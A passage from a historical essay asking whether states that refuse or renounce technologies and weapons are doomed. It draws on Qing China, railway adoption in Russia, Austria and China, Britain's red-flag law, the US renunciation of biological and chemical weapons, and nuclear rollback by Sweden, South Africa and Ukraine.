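But none of these rules stopped the Qing army from buying or copying modern British guns. British ships anchored near Guangzhou every year, and officials could have studied them. In 1793 the British envoy George Macartney brought the Qianlong emperor field guns and a model of a 110-gun warship. He also offered to show a senior Manchu general British musket drill, and the general replied that it could hardly be new to him. When British troops looted the emperor's summer palace in 1860, they found some of Macartney's guns there,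 apparently unused.

Neglect therefore explains more of the army's weakness than prohibition does. The deliberate limits probably mattered more at sea, where a freer private industry might have produced better ships and crews. The court later refused some technology outright, as when officials bought and removed the Wusong railway in the 1870s, but by then China had lost two wars with Britain.

Someone who believes that giving up a technology dooms a state can fairly reply that the reason an army lacks a weapon makes no difference in battle. If a law had forbidden Qing officers to buy percussion muskets, their men would have stood in the rain at Guangzhou with the same useless matchlocks. This is a good argument for the second and third steps, but it is less persuasive on the fourth, because a government that decides to give up a weapon can still study it and watch what its rivals do with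 it. The Qing court did not know how far behind it was, and Lin's request for secrecy suggests that even officials who had found out were afraid to say so.

### Why one state fell and the other survived

The Mamluks lost their state in five months. The Qing declined relative to their rivals, but the dynasty lasted until 1912, seventy years after its first defeat by Britain. By then it had lost wars to Britain, France and Japan, and had given up Hong Kong, Taiwan and a huge territory north of the Amur and east of the Ussuri.

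Selim wanted to conquer Egypt and Syria, and he could march there from his own lands. Britain wanted trade and silver, and its 10,000 soldiers could not have governed some 400 million people. In both wars the enemy already had better weapons in quantity and could bring them to the places the state most needed to defend. Britain needed steamers and bases in India to do this, so Qing neglect would have been much less dangerous a century earlier.

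It is uncertain whether modern weapons would have saved the Qing from defeat. The Sikh kingdom in the Punjab hired veterans of Napoleon's armies in the 1820s and built up excellent artillery. At Ferozeshah in December 1845, its army killed nearly 700 soldiers on the British side in two days, about ten times as many as Britain lost in battle in the whole Opium War. Britain still won and annexed the Punjab in 1849. But the Punjab bordered British India, whereas the war with China was a distant quarrel over trade. The House of Commons had rejected a motion against the government's China policy by only nine votes. If Britain had suffered losses like those at Ferozeshah in China, it might have settled for much less.

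The fall of the dynasty in 1912 counts as doom, and the earlier defeats contributed to it by burdening the Qing with indemnities and making them look unfit to rule. But the Qing had seventy years to catch up, and Japan, which faced the same kind of warships from 1853, modernized much faster. The Qing did eventually build a modern army, but a mutiny by some of its troops in October 1911 began the revolution that overthrew them.

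## Railways, cars and the cost of adopting late

A ban can also weaken a state slowly, without a battle. If a government bans a technology that much of the economy could use, the country may grow more slowly than its rivals and, after a few decades, have less money for its army. To judge this danger, we need to know how late countries usually adopt new technologies and what the delay costs them.

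### Measuring the delay

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated adoption lags for 15 technologies in 166 countries over the past two centuries. An adoption lag is the number of years between a technology's invention and its first use in a country. The average lag was 45 years, and newer technologies spread faster than older ones. Differences in adoption accounted for at least a quarter of the differences in income per person between countries.

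Few countries recorded when they first used telephones or steamships, so the two economists inferred the dates from later figures on how much of each technology was in use. Use typically grows fast at first and then slows down. If two countries follow the same curve but one runs 30 years behind, that country adopted the technology 30 years later. A country may also adopt a technology early but never use much of it, which lowers the curve without delaying it. The shape of the curve helps to distinguish these cases, because low use that is still growing fast suggests that the technology arrived recently, while low use that has levelled off suggests that it arrived long ago and never caught on.

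Comin and Mestieri extended the method to 25 technologies in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022). They found that adoption lags in poor and rich countries have converged, but the gap in how heavily they use the technologies has widened. Late arrival explains a significant part of why incomes diverged in the nineteenth century, when most of the refusals in this section took place.

Technology gaps can also last a very long time. Comin, Easterly and Gong (2010), in *Was the Wealth of Nations Determined in 1000 BC?*, compared the technologies that societies had in 1000 BC, AD 0 and 1500 with incomes today. Easterly wrote in *Was the poverty of Africa determined in 1000 BC?* (2010) that differences already present in 1500 explain 78 per cent of today's income gap between sub-Saharan Africa and Western Europe. The paper suggests that this is because each technology a society adopts makes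 the next one cheaper to adopt. But EconLog (2016) points out that the technology people's ancestors had in 1500 predicts income today much better than the technology of the place where they now live, which predicts it only mildly. Australia had no iron or writing in 1500 and is rich now because of people who arrived later, so the skills and institutions that people carry with them seem to be what lasts.

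These results are correlations across countries, so we can't infer the effect of a ban from them. An adoption lag looks the same whether a government forbade a technology or nobody could afford it, and most of the 166 countries never banned any of the 15 technologies. Poverty both causes late adoption and results from it. In an earlier study, Comin and Hobijn found that countries adopted technologies faster if they had better-educated people, traded more openly and had already adopted the technologies that came before, and that the type of government also mattered. Each of these could raise incomes on its own. British India stayed very poor even though it opened its first passenger railway in 1853 and had one of the largest networks in the world by 1900.

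### Why a ruler might refuse a railway

Evidence about bans has to come from governments that could have had a technology and held it back. *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) models why a ruler would do this even though he could tax a richer country more heavily. New industries create newly rich people and crowds of workers, and either group may remove him from power.

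In the model, the ruler takes a fixed share of the country's output. Adopting a new technology costs him nothing and multiplies output by α. The citizens can replace him, at a cost that varies by chance. If he blocks the technology, they have a reason to replace him, because his successor will adopt it. If he adopts it, the upheaval wears away part of the advantage that keeps him in office. He therefore adopts only if:

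α × (chance of keeping power if he adopts) ≥ (chance of keeping power if he blocks)

The first chance is ½ + µ and the second is ½ + γµ − (α − 1), with both limited to the range from 0 to 1. Here µ stands for how secure the ruler is, and γ for how much more that security is worth to him while nothing changes. Suppose that the technology raises output by a fifth (α = 1.2) and that γ is 3:

| Ruler's security (µ) | Keeps power if he adopts | Keeps power if he blocks | Value of adopting | Value of blocking | Choice |
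|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (strong competitors) | 50% | 30% | 0.60 | 0.30 | Adopts |
| 0.2 (fairly secure) | 70% | 90% | 0.84 | 0.90 | Blocks |
| 0.5 (very secure) | 100% | 100% | 1.20 | 1.00 | Adopts |

A ruler with strong competitors has to adopt a new technology or lose office, and a very secure ruler can adopt it without fear. A ruler between these extremes blocks it because he could lose power by adopting it. Acemoglu and Robinson put the British landed aristocracy among the secure elites and the Russian and Habsburg monarchies in the middle.

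A foreign threat can lead a ruler to adopt a technology he would otherwise block. Suppose an invader has a one-in-three chance of conquering the country if the ruler blocks the technology, but only a one-in-five chance if he adopts it, because adoption makes the country richer and better able to defend itself. For the fairly secure ruler, the value of blocking falls to 0.60 and the value of adopting to 0.67, so he now adopts. This result is close to Waltz's idea of imitation. It implies that rulers mostly refuse technologies when they feel safe from their neighbours, and that many will adopt them once they feel threatened.

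### Russia and the Crimean War

Russia is the best example of such a change of mind. Under Nicholas I (1825–1855), officials worried that factories would gather discontented workers in the cities and that railways would let them travel. Even so, a short line outside St Petersburg opened in 1837, another linked Warsaw to the Austrian border by 1848, and Nicholas ordered the line from St Petersburg to Moscow against the advice of most of his ministers. Acemoglu and Robinson are therefore a little unfair when they say that Russia built only one railway line in his reign. But Russia was far behind, as these approximate track lengths in miles show.

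| | 1850 | 1860 | 1870 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 6,100 | 9,100 | 13,400 |
| Germany | 3,600 | 6,900 | 11,700 |
| France | 1,800 | 5,700 | 9,700 |
| Austria-Hungary | 1,000 | 2,800 | 6,000 |
| Russia | 300 | 1,000 | 6,700 |

When British, French and Ottoman troops landed in the Crimea in September 1854, Russia had no railway south of Moscow. Its army brought up food and powder by ox cart, and reinforcements from the Moscow region could take three months. British and French reinforcements came by sea in about three weeks. In early 1855 British contractors laid about seven miles of railway in some seven weeks, from the harbour at Balaklava towards the siege lines outside Sevastopol, the Russian naval base. Sevastopol fell in September 1855.

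Poor transport was one of several Russian problems. Most Russian infantrymen carried smoothbore muskets against enemies with rifles, and much of the army had to stay on the Baltic coast and the Austrian frontier in case the war spread. Even a tsar who strongly favoured railways might not have had a line to the Crimea in time. The 400-mile line from St Petersburg to Moscow took about nine years to build, and Sevastopol, which the railway did not reach until 1875, is more than twice that distance from Moscow.

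Russia lost a strip of territory and, until 1871, the right to keep a fleet in the Black Sea. The defeat was serious but came nowhere near destroying the state. Nicholas's successor, Alexander II, freed the serfs and started building railways on a large scale, and by 1870 Russia had more track than Austria-Hungary.

Russia still did not catch up in wealth. Angus Maddison's estimates, reproduced by Acemoglu and Robinson, put Russian output per person at about 64 per cent of the German level in 1820, 53 per cent in 1870 and 38 per cent in 1913. Russia fell behind faster after 1870, when it had embraced railways, than before. The late start may have done lasting damage, but serfdom and poor schooling would have held Russia back anyway, and nobody has separated their effects from those of the missing railways.

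Nicholas's officials were also right about the danger at home. Industry brought strikes and crowded workers' districts, and workers led much of the 1905 revolution and started the one that overthrew the monarchy in 1917. The policy may have made the tsars safer for a generation, even though it weakened Russia abroad.

### How backward were the Habsburgs?

The Habsburg emperor Francis I rejected a plan for a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country", according to a passage that Acemoglu and Robinson quote. He did allow a horse-drawn railway between Linz and Budweis in Bohemia. Francis died in 1835, and the first Austrian steam railway opened in 1837, only two years after the first German one. From 1841 the government planned and built main lines itself. The refusal was therefore too brief to explain much of what happened to the empire over the next eighty years.

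The empire did lose ground to Germany. Klein, Schulze and Vonyó (2017), in *How peripheral was the periphery?*, put income per person in its Austrian half at about 7 per cent above Germany's around 1820. By 1870 it was 77 per cent of the German level, and by 1913 only 60 per cent. But the same chapter also reports that in 1913 only the United States, Britain and Germany produced more machinery than Austria-Hungary, and that manufacturing in the Hungarian half grew by about 4 per cent a year from 1871 to 1912. The income averages are low partly because they include regions such as Galicia, in the north-east, which had 28 per cent of the Austrian half's people but less than 6 per cent of its manufacturing.

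The economic historians John Komlos and David Good looked for a jump in industrial growth after the revolution of 1848 forced out Metternich, the chancellor who had run the old system, and found none. Output had been growing steadily before the revolution and continued to do so. If hostile rulers had been holding industry back, growth should have sped up after his fall.

Cvrcek, in *Was the Industrial Revolution censored in Austria before 1848?*, thinks earlier researchers looked in the wrong place. He tested 259 series of yearly figures from 1815 to 1875 and agrees that economic activity shows no break around 1848. However, the figures for periodicals, technical schools and learned societies turn sharply upwards between 1848 and 1851, when the state relaxed its censorship and reformed the schools. Using four surveys of steam engines in Bohemia between 1841 and 1863, he also found that the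 districts that gained most from the reforms added steam engines fastest.

Towns may have founded technical schools because local firms already planned to buy steam engines, which would produce the same pattern. But the finding fits well with the work of Klein and colleagues, who also link Austria's slow productivity growth to weaker education than Germany's. If Cvrcek is right, the censors and the school curriculum did more harm than the emperor's veto of one railway, and a government can greatly slow a technology's spread without restricting it.

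The thinner railway network did put Austria at a military disadvantage. In the war of 1866, Prussia moved its troops towards Bohemia on five railway lines, while Austria had one line running north from Vienna. Prussia won within weeks, helped by a rifle that its soldiers could load lying down. The Habsburgs lost their place in German politics but kept their throne until November 1918, the same month the German emperor lost his despite having far more railways.

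### Nine miles of track near Shanghai

The Qing refused railways for longer. In 1876 the British trading firm Jardine, Matheson & Co. opened a nine-mile line from Shanghai to the port of Wusong without the government's permission. Qing officials agreed to buy it in instalments, and the company ran trains until the last payment in October 1877. The officials then had the line torn up and shipped the rails to Taiwan, where they lay rusting, according to *China's First Railroads* in Bodies and Structures 2.0.

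Officials gave practical reasons for opposing the railway as well as the superstition that writers often emphasize. In *Confucian Patriotism and the Destruction of the Woosung Railway, 1877*, the historian David Pong reports that they said railways disturbed feng shui (the harmony between buildings and the landscape), would put carriers and boatmen out of work, and would help foreign armies move inland. Shen Baozhen, who ordered the removal, was a reformer who had run China's most modern shipyard, and he meant to have the line rebuilt on Taiwan. *Merchants, Mandarins, and the Railway* (2015) attributes the outcome to the government's inability to raise money for large projects. Japan had solved that problem by borrowing in London, and opened its first railway in 1872.

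Losing nine miles of track did no measurable harm to an empire of some 400 million people, but the general reluctance behind that loss was much more harmful. Foreign merchants had been proposing railways since the 1860s, yet the court did not approve a major trunk line until 1889. By 1896 China had about 370 miles of track and Japan had about 2,300, roughly 60 times as much per person.

By then China had fought a war with Japan and lost. China had no railway to Korea when the fighting began there in July 1894, so it sent some of its soldiers by sea. A Japanese cruiser sank one of the steamers, which was carrying about 1,100 of them. Railways would have spared China the sinking and brought more troops to the front, but they would not have made up for poor training or a badly supplied navy.

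The officials' fear of foreign armies was reasonable too. In June 1900 an international force of about 2,000 men set out from Tianjin for Beijing by train, but Chinese fighters tore up the track and forced it to turn back. A railway could help an invader, but defenders could also disable it. The dynasty's last railway dispute was with its own subjects. In 1911 it took over the main provincial lines, and protests broke out in Sichuan. The court sent troops there from the garrison near Wuhan, where the October mutiny then began. The fairly secure ruler in Acemoglu and Robinson's account would have recognized this political risk.

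### The man with the red flag

Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 limited self-propelled road vehicles to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns, and required a person to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag. *Rhodri Marsden's Interesting Objects* (2015) repeats the popular view that the law stopped British innovation in road vehicles for more than 25 years.

According to Nicholson (1982), in *The Losing Battle, 1861–81*, the number of steam vehicles on the roads at first grew faster after the act, because it recognised them in law and ended the unfairly high tolls their owners had been paying. Parliament dropped the general requirement for the flag in 1878, though someone still had to walk in front. The petrol car did not exist until the mid-1880s, so the law held back cars for only about ten years, a period when they were rare and unreliable everywhere. In 1896 Parliament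 freed light vehicles from these rules and allowed them to travel at up to 14 miles an hour.

Foreman-Peck, in *'Technological Lock-in' and the Power Source for the Motor Car*, thinks the law did matter. Few people would invest in inventing a product they could hardly use, and by the time the law changed, others had a lead. France, which had good roads and no such law, made about 5,800 cars in 1900, more than the United States. But the British responded fast. By Foreman-Peck's count, 334 firms in Britain started making cars between 1895 and 1904, compared with 322 in France and only 94 in Germany, where Karl Benz had built the first practical petrol car.

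Output took longer to catch up. In 1913, seventeen years after the law changed, Britain made 34,000 vehicles, about three-quarters of France's 45,000, according to Grace's Guide's *1913 Automotive Facts and Figures*. The United States made about 400,000, far more than either, so the red flag cannot be the main reason Britain did not lead the industry. Britain passed France in the 1930s and was still ahead in 1962, with 1.67 million vehicles to 1.54 million, according to Motor Sport's *World production figures*. It lost the lead only after 1966, according to Auto Express' *UK car production surpasses France in 2013*. By then the Locomotive Act had been gone for seventy years, too long for it to be a plausible cause.

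### Duration and breadth

The harm from going without a technology depends heavily on the next best alternative, so even railways can be less essential than they look. In 1964 the economic historian Robert Fogel estimated that moving the same goods by canal, river and wagon would have cost the United States less than 5 per cent of national income in 1890. John Coatsworth later put the figure for Mexico, which is mountainous and has few navigable rivers, at about a quarter or more of national income in 1910. Both estimates probably understate the loss because they leave out some of the indirect benefits of railways, such as the engineers and ironworks they bring.

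Small losses in growth compound over time. If going without a technology cuts a country's growth by half a percentage point a year, its income will be about 5 per cent lower after ten years than it would have been, and about 22 per cent lower after fifty. A ban on one product can rarely reduce growth that much, because people put their money and skills into something else. British engineers who could not sell cars in 1890 could still make bicycles, ships and locomotives. But China without railways had higher transport costs in almost every trade, and fewer people who knew how to build or run anything similar.

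The cases fit this reasoning fairly well. Britain's restriction was narrow and, for cars, short, and the industry recovered. Francis I refused a much broader technology, but too briefly to matter much. The Russian and Chinese delays lasted decades and affected the whole economy, and both countries were still suffering the effects long after their governments changed course.

A handful of cases can't prove a rule, though, and the governments that refused railways longest also ruled mostly illiterate populations and struggled to raise money. British India's economy grew slowly despite a friendlier railway policy, and theirs probably would have too, so illiteracy and weak public finances probably explain some of the slow growth blamed on the bans. The same doubt applies to Ottoman printing. It is smaller for the bans that rich democracies have imposed since 1970, because those countries had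 plenty of schools, capital and engineers.

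## Biological and chemical weapons renounced while rivals kept them

In November 1969 the United States gave up biological weapons without asking the Soviet Union for anything in return. Over the next twenty years the Soviet Union secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The United States was rich, had excellent biologists and already possessed the weapons, so poverty and illiteracy do not confound this case as they do the case of Qing railways. If giving up a weapon that a rival keeps is enough to ruin a state, the United States should have suffered visible damage.

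### Nixon's decision

By the late 1960s, opponents of the war in Vietnam were criticising the American use of herbicides and tear gas there. In March 1968, thousands of sheep died in Utah after the Army tested nerve gas nearby. In April 1969, President Richard Nixon's defence secretary, Melvin Laird, expecting more criticism, asked for a review of chemical and biological weapons. Wampler (2001) published many of the declassified papers in *The September 11th Sourcebooks*.

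The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep an offensive biological programme as a deterrent and as insurance against a surprise advance by an enemy. According to Time's *Banning the Germs*, the Pentagon had long insisted that the United States had to match Soviet capabilities. Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, passed on a scientific panel's advice to renounce the weapons and destroy the stocks. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson sent his former colleague Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, studies arguing that the weapons were risky and of little use. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird proposed keeping only defensive research, and State Department officials recommended backing him.

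Jonathan Tucker's *A Farewell to Germs* (2002) sets out the strategic case for the US decision to renounce biological weapons. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack. Biological weapons worked slowly and depended on the weather, so commanders could not rely on them. They were also cheap, so if they became ordinary weapons, poor countries could threaten rich ones with mass death. The United States, as the strongest power, had the most to lose from that.

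Nixon's speechwriter William Safire asked him whether to keep a few biological weapons as a deterrent. Nixon replied, "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em." He announced the decision to renounce biological weapons on 25 November 1969 and extended it to toxins the following February. Neither he nor Kissinger mentioned it in his memoirs, so they probably didn't think they had given up much.

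Tucker was less sure that the weapons were useless, arguing in Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* that secret American field trials had shown they could kill on a huge scale. He thought Nixon was trying to convince other countries, misleadingly, that such weapons were not worth the effort. If so, the United States gave up powerful weapons, unlike the X-ray laser on Maas's list of abandoned technologies. But American nuclear weapons could already serve most of the same purposes.

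The ban mostly held. The Army destroyed its stocks, but the CIA kept a small supply in breach of Nixon's order until a Senate committee exposed it in 1975.

### What the Soviet Union built

Britain, which had already given up its biological weapons, proposed a treaty to ban them everywhere. The Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971, then negotiated the final text with the United States. The two governments dropped the British provisions for inspections. More than a hundred countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, and it came into force in 1975.

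According to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its programme at the end of 1971, a few months before it signed the Biological Weapons Convention. The programme dated back to 1928, but much of the new work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to be civilian. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 facilities, including factories that could begin mass production within a year if the leadership expected a major war. Strategic Studies Quarterly's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* puts the number of staff at 65,000.

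Nobody knows exactly why Soviet leaders did this. Leitenberg attributes the Soviet programme's survival to a small group of senior scientists, generals and defence-industry officials. Soviet officials also had some reason to think the Americans were lying. The FBI and the US Army had been feeding Moscow false information about American weapons research. Even after Nixon's announcement, a double agent told the Soviets that the US offensive programme was continuing in secret. The White House learned of the deception only in 1971 and had it stopped.

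Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports that Leitenberg and his co-author Raymond Zilinskas suggest this deception may have led to a massive expansion of Soviet work on anthrax. But after interviewing former Soviet officials and scientists, Leitenberg concluded that the deception did not affect the decision to violate the convention. Both claims could be true, because a false report can enlarge a programme without being the reason for it.

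In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab* reports 68 deaths. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. A Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt reported a germ accident that October, but Western experts argued about the cause for more than a decade. Meselson, whose studies had helped the case for renunciation, found the Soviet explanation plausible in the 1980s but later led the research team that disproved it.

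The West learned the scale of the programme only after October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. In *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, the journalist David Hoffman (2010) used Kremlin documents to trace Moscow's reaction. When the foreign ministry suggested sharing some information, the defence minister objected that this would contradict everything the Soviet Union had said. The American and British ambassadors protested in May 1990. That August the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, still told his American counterpart, "We have no biological weapons." Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted to the programme in 1992. Three of the military laboratories were still closed to foreign inspectors in 2014.

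### Did the Soviet Union gain anything?

The Soviet Union got no clear advantage from the programme. Leitenberg notes that Soviet bombers could not have delivered the weapons to the continental United States, apart from Alaska, and he found no evidence that the weapons had been put on intercontinental missiles. The likely targets were in Europe and China. The programme also could not deter or intimidate anyone while Soviet leaders denied it existed.

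Secrecy also made the Soviet research worse. The Arms Control Association's *Playing Offense and Defense on Biological Weapons* (2015) reviews interviews that Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of weapons programmes, conducted with former Soviet scientists. Some described colleagues inventing results to avoid punishment. Rules against talking to other laboratories also prevented scientists from passing on tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and never fully write down. The American programme had been much more open before 1969, so the Soviet effort was probably less effective than its size suggests.

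The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991 with its biological weapons programme intact. The United States, which had gone without biological weapons for 22 years, was then the strongest military power in the world. Giving them up clearly did not stop the United States from reaching that position, though it did not cause it either. The outcome had much more to do with the Soviet economy and the politics of Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms.

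One reply is that renunciation was never really tested, because the United States and the Soviet Union never went to war. In a European war, Soviet commanders might have used the weapons against ports, airfields and unvaccinated troops. An American president might then have hesitated to start a nuclear exchange over an epidemic, especially if nobody could prove that it was an attack. Disputes over the cause of an outbreak can last for years, as the one over Sverdlovsk did.

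A president who cannot tell whether an outbreak is an attack cannot retaliate, which is a good reason to doubt that nuclear weapons deter every kind of biological attack. But an American biological arsenal would have had the same weakness. Vaccines and better detection would have helped more, and Nixon's decision allowed both. The United States may still have lost some expertise, because people who no longer build a weapon have less practice in imagining what a rival could do with it.

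Another reply is that the Americans' calm proves little because they did not know what threat they faced. According to the Arms Control Association review, the political scientist Frank Smith claims that the United States was aware of the Soviet programme throughout the Cold War, but the review supports Leitenberg and Zilinskas's finding that Washington knew very little before 1989. If they are right, American policy in the 1970s and 1980s shows that a state can survive a rival's secret programme, but not how a government would behave if it knew about one.

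In 1969 the Pentagon suspected that the Soviet Union had biological weapons, but Nixon did not make his decision to renounce American ones conditional on what Moscow did. After Pasechnik defected, American and British leaders and diplomats pressed the Soviet government to close its programme, on as many as fifteen occasions by Leitenberg's count, but the United States did not restart its own. By then the Soviet Union was collapsing, so restraint was easier than it would have been in 1979.

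### The halt in chemical weapons

Nixon treated chemical weapons differently from biological ones. The United States kept about 30,000 tons of chemical weapons and said it would use the lethal ones only in retaliation. It stopped making more in 1969, while the Soviet Union continued production.

In the 1980s President Ronald Reagan's administration argued that if only the Soviet side could use gas effectively, NATO soldiers would be in danger. They would have to fight in hot, clumsy protective suits, while their opponents could choose when to wear theirs. A credible threat to retaliate with gas would remove that advantage, but a nuclear threat might not, because Soviet leaders might not believe it. This argument seriously challenges Nixon's view that nuclear weapons could replace the others.

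Congress took years to agree to new production of chemical weapons. In 1983 Vice President George Bush broke two tied Senate votes in favour of it, but the House of Representatives refused to fund it. The United States resumed production only in December 1987, eight months after Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union had stopped. In May 1991 Bush, by then president, promised to give up chemical weapons entirely once a treaty banning them came into force.

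The American halt in chemical weapons production lasted 18 years, and no Soviet attack or American concession in that time can be traced to it. The halt is a weaker test than the renunciation of biological weapons, because the United States still had its old chemical stock, though supporters of new production complained that much of it was obsolete.

### Cochrane's secret plan

Governments worried about cheap and terrible weapons long before 1969. In 1812 Thomas Cochrane, a British naval officer and later Earl of Dundonald, gave the Prince Regent a plan to drive French garrisons out of coastal forts with poisonous smoke. According to HistoryNet, a panel that included two admirals saw merit in the idea but feared that an enemy would learn of it and use it against Britain's defences. Cochrane promised to keep the plan secret, and he seems to have done so even while he commanded the navies of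 Chile and Brazil.

Three officers reconsidered the plan in 1847. They thought an ordinary smokescreen might be useful but advised against the poisonous smoke, even as an experiment. They reasoned that Britain could not keep such a weapon to itself, because using it once would show everyone how it worked. They also thought the poisonous smoke was contrary to civilised warfare.

When the Crimean War began, Cochrane offered to use his secret plan against the Russian fortresses of Kronstadt and Sevastopol. Another panel advised against it in 1854. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, the prime minister, Lord Palmerston, told the House of Commons in May 1855 that the panel had found "difficulties of execution" and doubted the results. An MP who supported Cochrane complained that officials had made him reveal the secret to seven or eight people, so its first victims might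 be British. A few days later, Hansard records, Palmerston said he had referred the plan to several scientists, including Michael Faraday.

Britain did not rule out Cochrane's plan for good, despite moral scruples and the fear that others would copy it. In August 1855 Palmerston wrote privately to his war secretary that they should let Cochrane try. If the plan worked, he reasoned, it would save British and French lives, and if it failed, most of the ridicule would fall on Cochrane. Sevastopol fell the next month, before anyone had used the plan. Britain might well have abandoned its restraint if the siege had lasted longer.

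Britain defeated Napoleon and Russia without the smoke, but no rival had it either, so we can't tell from this case what happens when an enemy adopts a weapon that a state has rejected. The case is more useful as evidence about how rivals copy weapons. Germany released chlorine gas at Ypres in April 1915, and Britain replied with gas at Loos in September. Germany's lead lasted five months, about as short as the officers of 1847 would have expected. The Soviet biological programme also fits their reasoning. Leitenberg observes that almost every line of its research after 1972 followed something already visible in the earlier American programme, and that the Pentagon had carelessly published some of the details. A leading state that develops a new weapon may help its rivals develop it too.

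### Other ways to deter an attack

Britain could turn down Cochrane's plan because it had the strongest navy in the world, and the United States could give up biological weapons because it had nuclear ones. The Gulf War of 1991 came closer to testing whether other weapons could replace the ones a state had given up. Iraq had chemical weapons and, as it admitted in 1995, had also loaded biological agents into bombs and missile warheads. Before the fighting, President Bush wrote to Saddam Hussein, the Iraqi president, that using either would bring the "strongest possible response", and Iraq used neither.

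The nuclear threat may not have been what deterred Iraq. The same letter warned Iraq not to destroy Kuwait's oil wells, and Iraqi troops set fire to hundreds of them. Bush had also privately decided not to retaliate with nuclear or chemical weapons. Saddam may have feared that the coalition would march on Baghdad, which it could have done with ordinary tanks and aircraft. In that case, conventional strength was the substitute for the renounced weapons. The Iraqi programme shows that Nixon's example had not persuaded every weaker state that biological weapons were worthless.

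Iran shows what can happen when a state has no substitute for the weapons it renounces. Iraq attacked Iranian troops with chemical weapons from 1983 to 1988, and for most of that time Iran had little to reply with. One of its wartime ministers later said that Ayatollah Khomeini, the country's leader, had forbidden such weapons on religious grounds. Iran had no nuclear weapons and no powerful ally, and other governments did little to stop the attacks. The attacks caused tens of thousands of casualties, and fear of gas attacks on its cities was one of the reasons Iran accepted a ceasefire in 1988. The rival's advantage did great harm, so the third step of the belief clearly held. But Iran survived the war with its government and pre-war borders intact.

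A state deciding whether to abstain therefore has to consider what else it could use against the same threat. Several of Russia's neighbours have left the treaty banning anti-personnel mines since 2025 because they no longer thought their other defences were enough. This is hardest for a state giving up nuclear weapons, because it has no stronger weapon of its own to fall back on.

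## States that gave up nuclear weapons

People who think giving up a powerful weapon ruins a state often cite Ukraine and Libya. Ukraine handed over the nuclear weapons on its territory in the 1990s, and Russia invaded it in 2014 and again in 2022. Libya ended its nuclear programme in 2003, and its government fell in 2011. Defenders of restraint tend to cite Sweden and South Africa in response.

### How many states stopped

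*When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek, 2017) lists 31 countries that at least explored a nuclear weapons programme. Of these, 17 launched one and 10 acquired weapons they could deliver. South Africa later dismantled its bombs, so 22 of the 31 have none today. The 22 include Switzerland, Australia, Argentina, Brazil and South Korea, whose abandoned plans few people remember.

Most of the 22 states have kept their independence and avoided violent revolution since they ended their nuclear weapons efforts. Libya, Iraq and Syria are exceptions, but Iraq and Syria did not give up their programmes voluntarily. Inspectors dismantled Iraq's programme after the country's defeat in 1991, and Israel bombed Syria's reactor in 2007.

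This count alone can't show how risky it is to give up the bomb, because the states that stopped were often the ones that needed it least. *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation* (Monteiro and Debs, 2014) classifies states by how serious a threat they faced, how strong they were compared with their enemies, and how much protection they had from allies. A country with a powerful ally or no dangerous neighbour can give up the bomb easily, and would probably be safe either way.

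### Sweden

Sweden started nuclear weapons research in 1945. It was neutral, and by the late 1950s its commanders wanted about 100 small bombs to use against a Soviet landing. The country had good physicists, its own uranium and a modern aircraft industry, so it could probably have built them. The governing Social Democrats were divided and kept postponing the decision. Meanwhile, the armed forces realised that the bomb would take money from their aircraft and ships. Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1968 and ended the programme.

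Sweden received no public promise of protection in return. But American officials had privately agreed in 1960 that the United States should be prepared to help Sweden against a Soviet attack, and Swedish officers made secret preparations to receive Western help.

Sweden was not attacked after it gave up its nuclear weapons program. In 1981 a Soviet submarine, probably carrying nuclear torpedoes, ran aground near a Swedish naval base, but the crisis ended without a fight. Sweden stayed outside NATO until March 2024, when it joined because of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. By then it had gone more than fifty years without nuclear weapons or a formal ally. However, Sweden relied on other countries' weapons for some of its safety, and a state that no other country has a reason to defend could not do the same.

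### South Africa

South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs in the 1980s and began a seventh. Its leaders planned to reveal them to Western governments if Soviet-backed forces threatened the country, hoping to frighten the United States into helping.

That danger had faded by the time F. W. de Klerk became president in 1989. Cuba had agreed to withdraw its troops from Angola, where South African forces had been fighting them. De Klerk wanted to end his country's isolation, so he ordered engineers to take the bombs apart. He may also have wanted to keep them from a future black-majority government. South Africa joined the NPT in 1991, but de Klerk did not tell parliament about the bombs until 1993. Other governments lifted their sanctions mainly because he was ending apartheid, not in exchange for the weapons.

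Nobody attacked South Africa after it gave up its nuclear weapons. White minority rule ended in 1994, but through negotiations and an election, so South Africa does not count as a doomed state. The bombs could hardly have saved the old regime from labor strikes, sanctions and unrest in the cities.

South Africa's nuclear weapons had not helped it much abroad. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann's *Standoffs* (2017) lists six occasions in 1981 and 1985 when South Africa threatened nearby countries to make them stop supporting the African National Congress. All six threats failed. But South Africa was keeping its bombs secret at the time, so these failures are weak evidence of what an open arsenal could have achieved.

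### What Ukraine had and what it received

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, it left about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads, 176 intercontinental missiles and several dozen bombers in Ukraine. This was the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal. Ukraine's parliament had declared in 1990 that the country would become non-nuclear, but its leaders began to hesitate. Blair (1993), in *Ukraine's Nuclear Backlash*, traces their hesitation to the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991. The plotters sent the commander of the Soviet ground forces to Kyiv, where he threatened to move the army in if Ukraine did not obey.

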